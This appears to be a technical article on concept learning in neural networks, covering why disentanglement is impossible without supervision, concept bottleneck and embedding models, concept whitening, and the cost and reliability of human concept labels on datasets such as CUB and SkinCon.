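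$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

so a small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of $f(z)$. The coordinates of $f(z)$ are thoroughly mixed versions of the factors, yet they could have generated the same data.

The simplest case has two factors, size $s$ and colour $c$, measured so that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Because they are independent, their joint density is the product of the two curves:

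$$p(s, c) = \frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(s^2 + c^2)/2}.$$

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get two mixtures:

$$u = \frac{s + c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{c - s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Squaring and adding gives $u^2 + v^2 = s^2 + c^2$, because the terms in $sc$ cancel. A rotation also leaves areas unchanged, so the density of the mixtures is

$$p(u, v) = \frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(u^2 + v^2)/2}.$$

This is again the product of two standard bell curves, so $u$ and $v$ are independent standard Gaussians, just like size and colour.

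Suppose the true process draws $s$ and $c$ at random and produces the image $G(s, c)$. A second process could draw $u$ and $v$ instead, calculate $s = (u - v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $c = (u + v)/\sqrt{2}$, and produce $G(s, c)$ from those. Both processes produce the same images equally often. A learner that sees only images therefore has no grounds for preferring size and colour to the two mixtures, however many images it sees. Three images show how different the two descriptions are:

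| Image | Size $s$ | Colour $c$ | Mixture $u$ | Mixture $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| B: A enlarged | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| C: A recoloured | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | 0.71 |

Enlarging or recolouring the object changes both mixtures, so neither corresponds to a property that anyone would name.

The full proof covers other distributions by converting each factor separately into a Gaussian, applying a rotation or reflection that mixes all the factors, and converting the results back. For most distributions, this combined map bends the space as well as rotating it, so the theorem relies on the data-generating process being free to undo any such bending. If the process can only add factors together in fixed proportions, and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, a 1994 result shows that a learner can separate them. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between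 −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, which a learner can distinguish from the original square.

The proof covers only independent factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, says its authors expect a similar result for dependent ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores any structure that real data-generating processes may have. Some models may naturally learn the true factors even though the data alone don't require it.

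### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They used six methods based on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (ten in these experiments) and rebuilds the image from them. Most of the methods add a penalty that pushes these numbers towards statistical independence. Such a penalty can't help in the Gaussian example, because the mixtures are as independent as the true factors. The team trained more than 12,000 models, using six settings per method, seven data sets and 50 random seeds, which fix random choices such as the network's starting values.

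Because the researchers knew the true factors of every image, they could score how well each model had separated them. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Some models separated the factors well, but nobody could tell which ones without labels. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilt its images, showed no consistent relation to the scores. The team also tried choosing the method and setting on one data set and using them on another. The resulting models did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in only 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the team also changed the score used for judging.

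These results come from simple data sets, such as single shapes in random colours, and the team fixed the six settings for each method beforehand. Other settings might have worked better, but a user with only unlabelled images would have had no way to find them.

### Breaking the tie with a few labels

The theorem doesn't apply once a learner observes some of the factors. If someone labels the sizes of images A, B and C as 1, 2 and 1, $s$ fits the labels exactly. The mixture $u$ doesn't fit, because it has the same value for B and C, whose sizes differ.

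Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, measured how many labelled images are enough. They trained more than 52,000 models on four data sets, with 100 labelled images (0.01% to 0.5% of a data set) or 1,000, along with many unlabelled ones. They used the labels either to pick the best of many models trained without labels or to guide the training itself.

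Both worked with 100 labelled images. Guiding the training gave the better result in 70.5% of comparisons. Training on the labelled images alone did worse than methods that also used the unlabelled ones, so the unlabelled images helped, though they were not enough on their own.

The labels could also be rough. The team tried rounding each factor to at most five values, replacing 10% of the values with random ones, and labelling only two factors per image. None of these changes greatly harmed the results, although with 100 images labelled for only two factors, using the labels to guide training was no better than using them to pick a model afterwards. They advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

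The 100 labeled examples were images, each with a value for every factor except in the two-factor test. These values came from the known process that generated each data set, so the study shows how few labels can be enough when somebody already knows the complete list of factors. The paper also notes that picking a good-looking model by eye is a form of supervision, which researchers should report.

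### Breaking the tie with pairs

A learner can also do without factor labels if it is given pairs of images and the information that the two images in each pair share at least one factor. In the table, images A and B share a colour but have no mixture value in common, so the learner can reject the mixtures without being told which factor the images share. Two nearby frames of a video of a robot arm might form such a pair, since some joints will have moved while others have stayed still.

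Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs are enough under certain assumptions. The factors must be independent and continuous, and the process that turns them into images must be smooth and reversible. The number of factors that change must be known and the same for every pair. The sets of shared factors must also vary enough that, for each factor, two randomly chosen sets sometimes have only that factor in common. A learner with unlimited pairs can then recover every factor, but not the order of the factors or the scale used for each.

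In practice the team estimated the number of changed factors from the data. They trained 6,000 models on pairs of images from five data sets, including one with real images of a robot, and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. The models trained on pairs separated the factors more reliably, and the team could choose among them without factor labels. These models did best when few factors changed between the two images.

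Information about the pairs helped only if it was complete. When the researchers gave an older method information about only one of the factors that had changed, its results got worse. The researchers built the pairs from known factor values, so the experiments don't show how easily someone could collect suitable pairs from ordinary photographs.

### Later results on identifiable concepts

Theorists call a factor identifiable if it is the same, apart from harmless differences such as order or scale, in every model that fits the data perfectly and satisfies the stated assumptions. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that a guarantee allowing fewer differences generally requires stronger assumptions. Most later results replace labels for individual factors with information about how the data were collected.

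In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) tried to recover only a chosen set of concepts instead of every factor. They define a simple concept as a direction $a$ in latent space, and an input has the concept to degree $b$ if $\langle a, Z \rangle = b$, where $Z$ is the input's point in that space. The learner receives a general data set and others filtered by concept, such as one with only dark red objects. The map from latent space to inputs must be differentiable and one-to-one, and the concepts' directions must be linearly independent.

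Under these and some other mild assumptions, $n$ simple concepts require only $n + 2$ data sets, whereas most earlier guarantees required about as many data sets as the latent space has dimensions. Ten concepts would require 12 data sets, even in a space of a thousand dimensions. But someone has to think of each concept, such as "dark red", and pick out the matching images, as with the example sets for TCAV. The guarantee therefore covers known concepts but not the rest of the latent space.

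*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) uses classes, such as species, instead of concept labels. It shows that, if the classes are diverse enough, a learner can identify hidden concepts by comparing classes, without assuming what the concepts are like. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) studies a related case in which observed attributes of the data affect how common each hidden concept is. In both cases the learner has information beyond the raw inputs but needs no concept labels.

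Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general method for determining which assumptions are sufficient. One of their examples shows that the problem also arises with discrete factors. Suppose a network's output takes two values, $u$ and $v$, each half of the time. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one always producing $u$ and the other always producing $v$. Another is that one concept, present three quarters of the time, produces $u$ in two thirds of cases and $v in the rest, while a second concept, present the remaining quarter of the time, always produces $v$. Under both explanations, $u$ occurs exactly half of the time. But when the output is $v$, the concept is known with certainty under the first explanation, while under the second each concept has a probability of one half.

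The ambiguity under rotation also arises in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), which considers a learner that observes many related tasks. Under its assumptions, the learner can use the data to identify the space that the concepts span, but not the individual directions within it. If size and colour spanned that space, the learner would know that the tasks depended on that two-dimensional space but could not tell $s$ and $c$ from $u$ and $v$.

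### Recovering a factor and knowing its name

Even when a model recovers the factors perfectly, they remain unnamed. After learning from pairs, a model may have one number that follows colour and another that falls as size rises, without any label showing which is which. A person can find out by changing one number at a time and looking at the resulting images, so the work grows with the number of factors rather than the number of images.

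This works only if the model represents each concept separately. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a network that learns to add handwritten digits without being told what each digit is. If the network has only shuffled the digits' names consistently, for example by using "8" for every 4, we can correct the names by comparing them with labelled digits. If it uses "6" for two different digits, no renaming can separate them. Renaming also can't recover size or colour from the mixture $u$, even though a person can describe it as "size plus colour".

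*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) makes this inspection part of the method. Its model learns groups from unlabelled images and gives them codes such as "A3". A person can look at examples of each group and merge two that both mean "purple", or delete one that makes no sense. The paper acknowledges that concepts learned without supervision may not match what people know about a subject. Barez and colleagues think concepts that have no ordinary name are underexplored.

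### What the theorem implies for large networks

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible data-generating process, but it doesn't show that a particular trained network has mixed its concepts together. A classifier has learned from class labels, and its architecture and training may favour some directions over others. The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* is evidence of this, but Bau and colleagues needed Broden's labels to run it.

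The 12,000 models are also weak evidence about large networks, because they learned from simple images without labels. But they show that a standard architecture and a sensible training goal can fail to reliably separate the factors.

The theorem bears more directly on methods that search a network's activations without concept labels, since these need some assumption to choose one set of directions over another. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that activations are sums of fixed directions and that only a few are active for any input. Suppose "striped" and "wheeled" are two such directions, and most photographs show neither. A photograph of a zebra then needs only the first direction, but it would need both if the pair were rotated, so the original pair gives the simpler description. If the assumptions hold, they can single out one set of directions. But Squires and Ravikumar point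 out that retraining with a different random seed can produce very different features, so in practice the assumptions don't always determine a single set.

Unlabelled activations can sometimes show that such an assumption is false, for instance if no small set of directions reproduces them well. They can't show that it is true, because a mixed set of factors with a more complicated generating process would fit the activations equally well.

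## Training networks on concept labels, from 2020

Concept labels can determine which of several equally good descriptions a network uses, but only if they are available while the network is learning. Fitting a probe afterward doesn't change the network, so one that has mixed "striped" with "grassy" will still mix them. In 2020, two research groups proposed using the labels during training.

### The concept bottleneck model

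Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resized one layer of an ordinary image network to hold one number for each concept on a list. They trained each number to match its concept's labels and passed only these numbers to the later layers. Given an X-ray of a knee, the first part of the model predicts features such as bone spurs, and the second part predicts the severity of arthritis from those predictions. The model needs concept labels for training but not for new X-rays.

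Systems for recognising faces and animals already worked this way in 2009, before the approach had its name. Networks trained directly from image to answer soon outperformed them, which left the impression that using named concepts reduces accuracy.

In the first section's notation, $f(x) = g(h(x))$, the layer's output $h(x)$ is now the list of concept scores. Let $h_i(x_j)$ be the score for concept $i$ on input $x_j$, $a_{ij}$ the matching label, $a_j$ all the labels for that input, and $y_j$ the right answer. The loss $L_C$ measures how far the concept scores are from their labels, and $L_Y$ measures how far the network's answer is from $y_j$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training.

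The independent scheme trains the two parts separately:

$$\min_h \sum_{i,j} L_C(h_i(x_j), a_{ij}) \quad \text{and} \quad \min_g \sum_j L_Y(g(a_j), y_j).$$

Here $g$ learns from the human labels, although on new images it will receive the predictions of $h$, mistakes included.

The sequential scheme trains $h$ in the same way, keeps it fixed, and then trains $g$ on its predictions:

$$\min_g \sum_j L_Y(g(h(x_j)), y_j).$$

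This lets $g$ learn to give less weight to a concept that $h$ often gets wrong.

The joint scheme trains both parts at once:

$$\min_{g,h} \sum_j \Big[ L_Y(g(h(x_j)), y_j) + \lambda \sum_i L_C(h_i(x_j), a_{ij}) \Big].$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count in training. As it approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained without concept labels, and as it grows large, the model approaches the sequential one. At intermediate values, training can move a concept score away from its label if that improves the answer. This makes leakage possible, because the score can then carry information beyond the concept it is named for.

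### Results on knees and birds

The knee data contain 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, and the task is to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. Radiologists had also graded 18 other features of the knees. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of these because they were absent from at least 95% of the training data, which left too few positive examples to learn from. With 21,340 training X-rays and 10 concepts, training required more than 213,000 concept labels. Adding an eleventh concept would require another 21,340 labels and a new round of training, because the number of concepts sets the size of the layer.

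The bird data contain 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. The team gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote.

| Model | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
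| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The knee errors are root mean square errors, which measure how far predictions typically are from the true values. The grade error is measured in steps on the grading scale. The concept errors are measured in standard deviations, so always guessing a concept's average would give an error of about 1.

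On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. This was a favourable test because radiologists use the features on the concept list to decide the grade, so the concepts nearly defined the answer. On the bird task, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the independent model's was 6.5 points higher.

The last row of the table shows how well linear probes recovered the concepts from the ordinary network. Most of the 112 attributes are absent from most birds, so a low error rate is easy to reach. The F1 score, which ignores correctly predicted absences, was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes. Koh and colleagues conclude that if people already know which concepts practitioners use, it helps to train on them directly instead of hoping to find them afterwards.

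Koh and colleagues also tested whether the bottleneck made models less dependent on backgrounds. They cut the birds out of their photographs and gave each species its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. A concept such as black wings occurs in many species, and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background is less predictive of the concept than of the species. They caution that another concept list might not have this effect.

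### Fewer X-rays, more labels

A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the knee data was roughly as accurate as an ordinary network trained on all of it. This takes fewer X-rays but nearly three times as many labels. The ordinary network needs 21,340 grades, while a quarter of the training set is 5,335 X-rays, which need 58,685 labels at one grade and ten concept labels each. Koh and colleagues argue that this can be a good trade in medicine, where a new example may require an invasive procedure, while a doctor who is already looking at an image can add labels with little extra work. On birds there was hardly any saving, as the joint model was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary network when images were scarce.

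A simplified analysis suggests when concept labels should help. Suppose the input has $d$ numbers and there are $k$ concepts. Each concept is a linear function of the input plus random noise, and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise of its own. Let $r$ be the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the answer. Excess error is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. As the number of training examples grows,

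$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the ordinary model}} \leq \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}.$$

With 10 concepts and 1,000 input numbers, the ratio is at most 0.1 if the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the answer, and at most about 0.5 if they are equally noisy. At least in this linear setting, concepts therefore help most when they are few and have little noise.

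### Correcting a concept by hand

Because the answer depends only on the concept scores, a person can overwrite a wrong score and let the model recalculate its answer. This is an intervention. Suppose a model has three concepts, and its second part is the linear predictor

$$g = 3\,c_{\text{striped}} + 2\,c_{\text{hoofed}} + c_{\text{maned}} - 4,$$

which predicts "zebra" when the result is positive. For a badly lit photograph of a zebra, the model predicts 0.2 for "striped", 0.9 for "hoofed" and 0.8 for "maned". The result is 0.6 + 1.8 + 0.8 − 4 = −0.8, so the model misses the zebra. A person who can see the stripes sets the first score to 1. The result becomes 3 + 1.8 + 0.8 − 4 = 1.6, and the answer changes to "zebra".

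The correction of 0.8, multiplied by the weight of 3, raised the result by 2.4. Raising "maned" from 0.8 to 1 would have added only 0.2 and left the answer wrong. The benefit depends on which concepts people correct, so *Measuring What Matters* (2026) limits the number of corrections and measures how much they improve the model's performance.

An intervention changes a number inside the model, whose weights need not describe causes. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score could then make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing a patient's swelling would not affect the arthritis.

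In the knee experiment, a program rather than a doctor replaced the predicted concept scores with the radiologists' labels, starting with the concepts that had helped most on separate validation data. Replacing two of the ten scores reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of these labels came from a single radiologist, so the result suggests that a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone. Koh and colleagues say that showing this would take careful studies with people.

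The benefit of corrections also depended on the training scheme. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others before any corrections but the most accurate once all ten scores had been replaced, because its second part had been trained on the true labels. In a joint model with $\lambda$ at only 0.01, replacing the predicted scores with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. Its scores had stopped matching their labels closely, so the second part had not learned to use the true values correctly. Corrections also helped less when the team replaced the small network in the second part with a linear one, even though accuracy before corrections was similar. The team could not explain why.

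On birds, the program corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and a large gain required correcting several of these groups. One difficulty was that the second part of the sequential and joint models reads raw scores, which can take any value, so no number obviously means "definitely present". The team used an extreme value from the training data. A joint model that passed on probabilities between 0 and 1 responded better to corrections, but its error before any corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used raw scores. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) evaluates several further methods of intervention and reports similar findings for independent and joint models.

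The gain on birds is probably overstated. The corrections came from the majority vote for the bird's true species, so each one indirectly gave the model information about that species. A person looking at the photograph would sometimes misjudge a colour, or see a bird that differs from most of its species.

### Concept whitening

A bottleneck needs concept labels on the same images used to train the network on its task. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) removed this requirement by taking the concepts from a separate collection of images.

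They were responding to a weakness of concept vectors in ordinary networks. If a layer's activations form a long, thin cloud, the arrows from its centre to the striped photographs and to the wheeled ones may point in nearly the same direction, even though the concepts are unrelated. Chen and colleagues therefore insert a module that first whitens the activations, which means centring them on zero and rescaling them so that the cloud is equally wide in every direction and no two axes are correlated. The module then rotates the result:

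$$z' = Q^{T} W (z - \mu), \qquad W^{T}W = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

Here $z$ is the layer's activations for one input, $\mu$ is their average, $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together, and $Q$ is the rotation. Whitening alone does not determine $Q$, because of the same freedom to rotate that prevented a learner from distinguishing size and colour from their mixtures. Training uses the concept examples to choose $Q$ so that each concept's examples lie, on average, as far as possible along that concept's own axis, with all the axes at right angles.

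The network learns its task from the main images, and after every 20 batches the program adjusts $Q$ using a separate collection of concept images. In the main experiments, the task was to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The concepts came from MS COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object with boxes. For each concept, Chen and colleagues took every image marked with that object and cropped it to the box. No photograph needed both scene and concept labels.

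Users can add the module to a network that has already been trained, and one more pass of training on the scene photographs was enough. Across four standard networks, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original. Users have to choose the concepts before this extra training.

In an ordinary network, activations for images of two different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74, meaning they pointed in similar directions. With whitening, the average was 0.05, close to a right angle. Adding only a loss that trained the network to distinguish the concepts left the average at about 0.74, so a network can classify concepts well without giving them separate directions.

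An axis can still fail to represent the concept it is named after. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the second layer, the images furthest along the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. That layer was too early in the network to recognise airplanes, so training aligned the axis with the closest feature the layer could represent. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping the axes at right angles can be wrong for concepts that tend to occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky".

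Whitening also gives people less control than a bottleneck does. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues assigned concepts to three or seven axes at a time, and the network could still base its answer on all the others. For a case study on skin lesions, they chose the two concepts "age < 20" and "size ≥ 10 mm" because the dataset happened to record them.

### Concept embedding models

Koh's model gives each concept a single number, which can be too little when the list leaves out something the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the number with a vector. For each image and each concept $i$, their network calculates one vector for the concept being present, $v_i^{+}$, and one for its being absent, $v_i^{-}$. It predicts the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present from both vectors, then mixes them in that proportion:

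$$v_i = p_i v_i^{+} + (1 - p_i) v_i^{-}.$$

Suppose the vectors for "striped" are (3, 1) and (−1, 2) for the badly lit zebra, and the predicted probability is 0.2. The mixture is 0.2 × (3, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 2) = (−0.2, 1.8). If a person sets the probability to 1, the mixture becomes (3, 1). To prepare the model for such corrections, the training program replaces each predicted probability with the true label a quarter of the time.

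Like a joint bottleneck, the model needs a label for every listed concept on every training image. The list must again be fixed before training, since each concept has its own part of the network. With 16 numbers per vector, the 112 bird concepts take up 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

| Model | Birds | Faces | Exactly one of two concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | 77.1% | 30.6% | 99.2% |
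| Bottleneck with probabilities | 73.0% | 25.1% | 51.4% |
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no scores | 67.1% | 24.2% | 51.3% |
| Ordinary network | 73.4% | 26.8% | 99.3% |

These are accuracies, so higher is better. The bird figures are lower than those of Koh and colleagues, who used a different base network. In the face task, the right answer depends on eight attributes, but the models received labels for only six. Using a single number per concept should be most restrictive in this situation. On birds, the gain of about four points over the bottleneck with probabilities is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals slightly overlap.

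### What the vectors hold beyond the concept

The last column of the table shows where some of the extra accuracy comes from. The answer in that column's artificial task is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is present. All the models end in a linear layer, which adds a contribution from each concept. If each contribution depended only on its own concept, the totals for "A only" and "B only" would have the same sum as the totals for "both" and "neither", so the first pair could not both be high while the second pair were both low. The concept embedding model is right 99.2% of the time, so the vector named after one concept must also vary with the other.

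Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used an alignment score to test whether images with similar vectors have the same concept label. Their vectors mostly scored as high as the single-number models or higher. On birds they scored 86.1%, compared with about 81% for both single-number models. But an ordinary network trained without concept labels scored 82.1%. The researchers suspect this is because some bird concepts occur only in particular species, so grouping birds by species also groups them by concept. A high score therefore shows that a vector contains its concept, but the vector may contain much else. The vectors for "has white wings", for example, also grouped birds of the same species together.

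Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measured the extra information directly. They describe leakage between the concepts and the task as part of the design of concept embedding models, and also found leakage from one concept to another.

This extra information makes concept embedding models less dependent on a complete list of concepts. Given labels for only 28 of the 112 bird concepts, the model was still 76.8% accurate. It needed only a quarter of the labels, but its accuracy also means that those 28 concepts can't fully explain how it recognises a species.

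The effect on interventions is also mixed. On faces, concept embedding models gained far more from corrections than single-number models did. On birds, with a fuller concept list, independent bottlenecks tended to gain more from correct interventions but lost accuracy faster from wrong ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the wrong vector holds information useful for the task. This protects users from their own mistakes, but if a model keeps its answer after someone switches "striped" off, that concept may not have been the reason for the answer. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) develops a later version, MixCEM, and studies interventions on data that differ from the training data.

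### Designs from 2026 that still use given concepts

Many newer bottlenecks don't use concept annotations, as *AnyBottle* (2026) notes, but researchers have continued to develop designs that use given labels. Sinha and Zhang compared Koh's model and nine successors on six weaknesses, and none of the ten addressed all six. One weakness is that a model may predict a concept from the wrong part of the image.

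Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, address this by adding a step between the image and the concepts. A separate network divides the image into parts. The model matches each part to the most similar prototype, an example image part it selected during training, and assigns that prototype's list of concepts to the part. The second half of the model then predicts the answer from the concepts, as in Koh's design.

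A user can browse a table of the prototypes and their concepts. If the model has learned to recognise stripes by the grass behind zebras, a patch of grass may appear there with the label "striped". The user can correct the label or delete the prototype, which changes the model's behaviour on every later image that would have matched it, whereas correcting a score in Koh's design changes the prediction for only one image. Colamonaco and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of other leading bottleneck models.

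This design needs more preparation than its predecessors. People or a vision-language model must supply the concept labels that the training objective attaches to image parts, and the network that divides images into those parts may need its own training. The table also shows only what the prototypes look like. A neural network still matches new image parts to prototypes, possibly for reasons a person wouldn't notice.

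Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, applies the approach on a much larger scale. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes about 33,000 "known" concepts trained on labels, about 100,000 more that the model learned without labels, and a remainder for whatever neither group captures. The labels come from an annotation pipeline called Atlas, according to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The same paper reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

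The remainder raises a problem that Koh and colleagues identified in 2020. Information that reaches the answer without passing through the named concepts may include what a user is trying to correct. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) included Steerling-8B in a test of several ways to correct language models' errors, using a function that replaces the predicted concept values with chosen ones. Overall, it concluded that such methods could not correct the errors, even where the models' internal representations were nearly perfect.

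## What human concept labels cost and how reliable they are

To train an ordinary classifier on $n$ photographs, people have to supply $n$ answers. A concept bottleneck model with $k$ listed concepts needs the same answers and also a label for every concept on every photograph, which makes

$$n + nk = n(k + 1)$$

labels in total. With 10,000 photographs and 100 concepts, that is 1,010,000 labels instead of 10,000.

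*Measuring What Matters* multiplies the annotation cost by the number of concepts. This formula counts judgements rather than money, and assumes that every label costs the same. But Koh and colleagues pointed out that an extra label costs less once someone is already looking at the image. A specialist's time also costs far more than a casual worker's.

### Who labelled the birds

The bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used come from the 2011 Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, or CUB. It has 11,788 images and lists 312 visual attributes, so a complete set of labels requires about 3.7 million judgements (11,788 × 312). If we assume for illustration that each judgement takes three seconds, the labelling would take about 3,000 hours. Workers who tick several attributes at a glance would need less time.

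Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these labels came from one Amazon Mechanical Turk worker per image. The worker recorded whether each attribute was present and scored their certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). Because each image had only one annotator, the labels can't show how often two workers would have agreed about the same bird.

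Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with one majority vote per species, then dropped attributes that were present in too few species, which reduced the 312 attributes to 112. With 200 species, their version of the dataset contains only 200 × 112 = 22,400 distinct concept values, less than 1% of the original number of judgements.

The vote pools about 59 images per species, so it should cancel many of the workers' random mistakes. But it also erases real differences within a species. If only the males have a red crown and most photographs show females, the vote labels the males "no red crown" too.

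### Doctors as annotators

Casual workers can judge the colour of a wing, but most medical concepts need a specialist. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) uses a vocabulary that dermatologists already share. A "plaque", for example, is a raised area more than 1 cm across but less than 1 cm high, while a "nodule" is at least 1 cm high. Two dermatologists chose 48 such terms. One dermatologist with six years' experience then labelled 3,230 images from the Fitzpatrick 17k collection and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images.

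Labelling these 3,886 images required 186,528 judgements. Daneshjou and colleagues call such work laborious but do not report hours or fees in the main text of their paper. If each image took a minute, the labelling alone would take a specialist about 65 hours. Choosing the terms and checking the labels would add to that.

The dermatologist worked from a list and ticked the terms that applied. A random sample of 323 images had 1,082 ticks, an average of about 3.3 per image. Ticking terms is much quicker than answering 48 separate questions, but an unticked box can mean that the dermatologist either ruled the term out or overlooked it.

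Daneshjou and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. First, another dermatologist reviewed the ticked terms for the 323 images and agreed with 97.6% of them. This check could not reveal missing ticks, because the second dermatologist saw only the terms that the first had ticked. Second, two more dermatologists independently labelled 956 images, and their labels agreed with the originals 94% of the time overall and 92% on the Fitzpatrick images.

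If those rates count all 48 terms, 92% agreement means that two dermatologists differed on nearly four terms per image, more than the first dermatologist usually ticked. As with the bird attributes, agreement on the many absent terms raises the rate.

Rare concepts add to the labeling work. The dermatologist had to check every Fitzpatrick image for all 48 terms, but only 22 terms had at least 50 examples. For each of those 22, Daneshjou and colleagues used 50 images with the term and 50 without it to learn a concept vector for an existing skin-cancer classifier. They then built a bottleneck from the vectors and tested how well it ranked malignant images above benign ones in the second collection. On this measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bottleneck scored 0.639 and the original classifier 0.595. On the darkest skin, they scored 0.542 and 0.528, not much better than guessing.

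*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026), a study of how concept annotations depend on skin tone, removed near-duplicate images from the Fitzpatrick part of SkinCon, leaving 2,217 of the 3,230. Images of dark skin fell from 424 to 242, a loss of 43%, compared with 23% for light skin. A concept that appears in 2% of images would then have about five examples on dark skin, too few to learn from or test on.

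Reusing existing records is cheaper than commissioning new labels. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) combines SkinCon with three other sources and maps their concepts to SkinCon's 48 terms. A language model did the mapping where clinicians had written free text instead of ticking boxes. The combined dataset, SkinLex, is five times the size of SkinCon. Omissions in free text are ambiguous, much like unticked boxes, because a doctor who doesn't mention scale on the skin may have seen none or may not have thought it worth recording.

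### A few datasets used by everyone

Few datasets have concept labels at all, so researchers keep returning to the same ones. *Measuring What Matters* counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020 and listed the faults in each one's labels. These are the seven most used:

| Dataset | Subject | Images | Concepts | Images × concepts | Papers | Faults in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
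| CUB | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 3,677,856 | 72 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 37,322 | 85 | 3,172,370 | 22 | Noisy, missing |
| CelebA | Faces | 202,599 | 40 | 8,103,960 | 21 | Noisy, subjective |
| SkinCon | Skin disease | 3,230 | 48 | 155,040 | 15 | Noisy, subjective |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | 14,154 | 10 | Subjective |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 14 | 3,140,424 | 7 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
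| OAI | Knee arthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 363,690 | 6 | Missing (noise could not be checked) |

Multiplying the number of images by the number of concepts gives the size of the complete grid, which can differ from the number of judgements people made. "Missing" means that some values were never recorded, for instance because a bird's legs were out of sight or a report didn't mention a finding. SkinCon was designed with concept-based models in mind, but CUB, CelebA and CheXpert were not. CUB appears in 72 of the 123 papers, so a fault in its labels affects much of what researchers believe about concept bottlenecks.

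### Two sets of labels for the same birds

Saralajew and colleagues audited CUB for those faults. They first compared the species-level labels with the workers' original labels for the same 112 attributes, and the two agreed on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers had marked as certain removed almost half of the pairs but raised agreement to only 84%, so workers' uncertainty isn't the main cause of the disagreement.

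In roughly 65% of the conflicts, the worker saw an attribute that the species-level label recorded as absent. This happens when only a minority of a species' photographs show the attribute. In the other conflicts, the attribute was typical of the species but the worker did not see it in that photograph. Some conflicts must also be workers' mistakes. For example, one image shows only a bird's head, but the worker marked attributes of the body and tail. The 82% therefore doesn't measure how often either set of labels is wrong.

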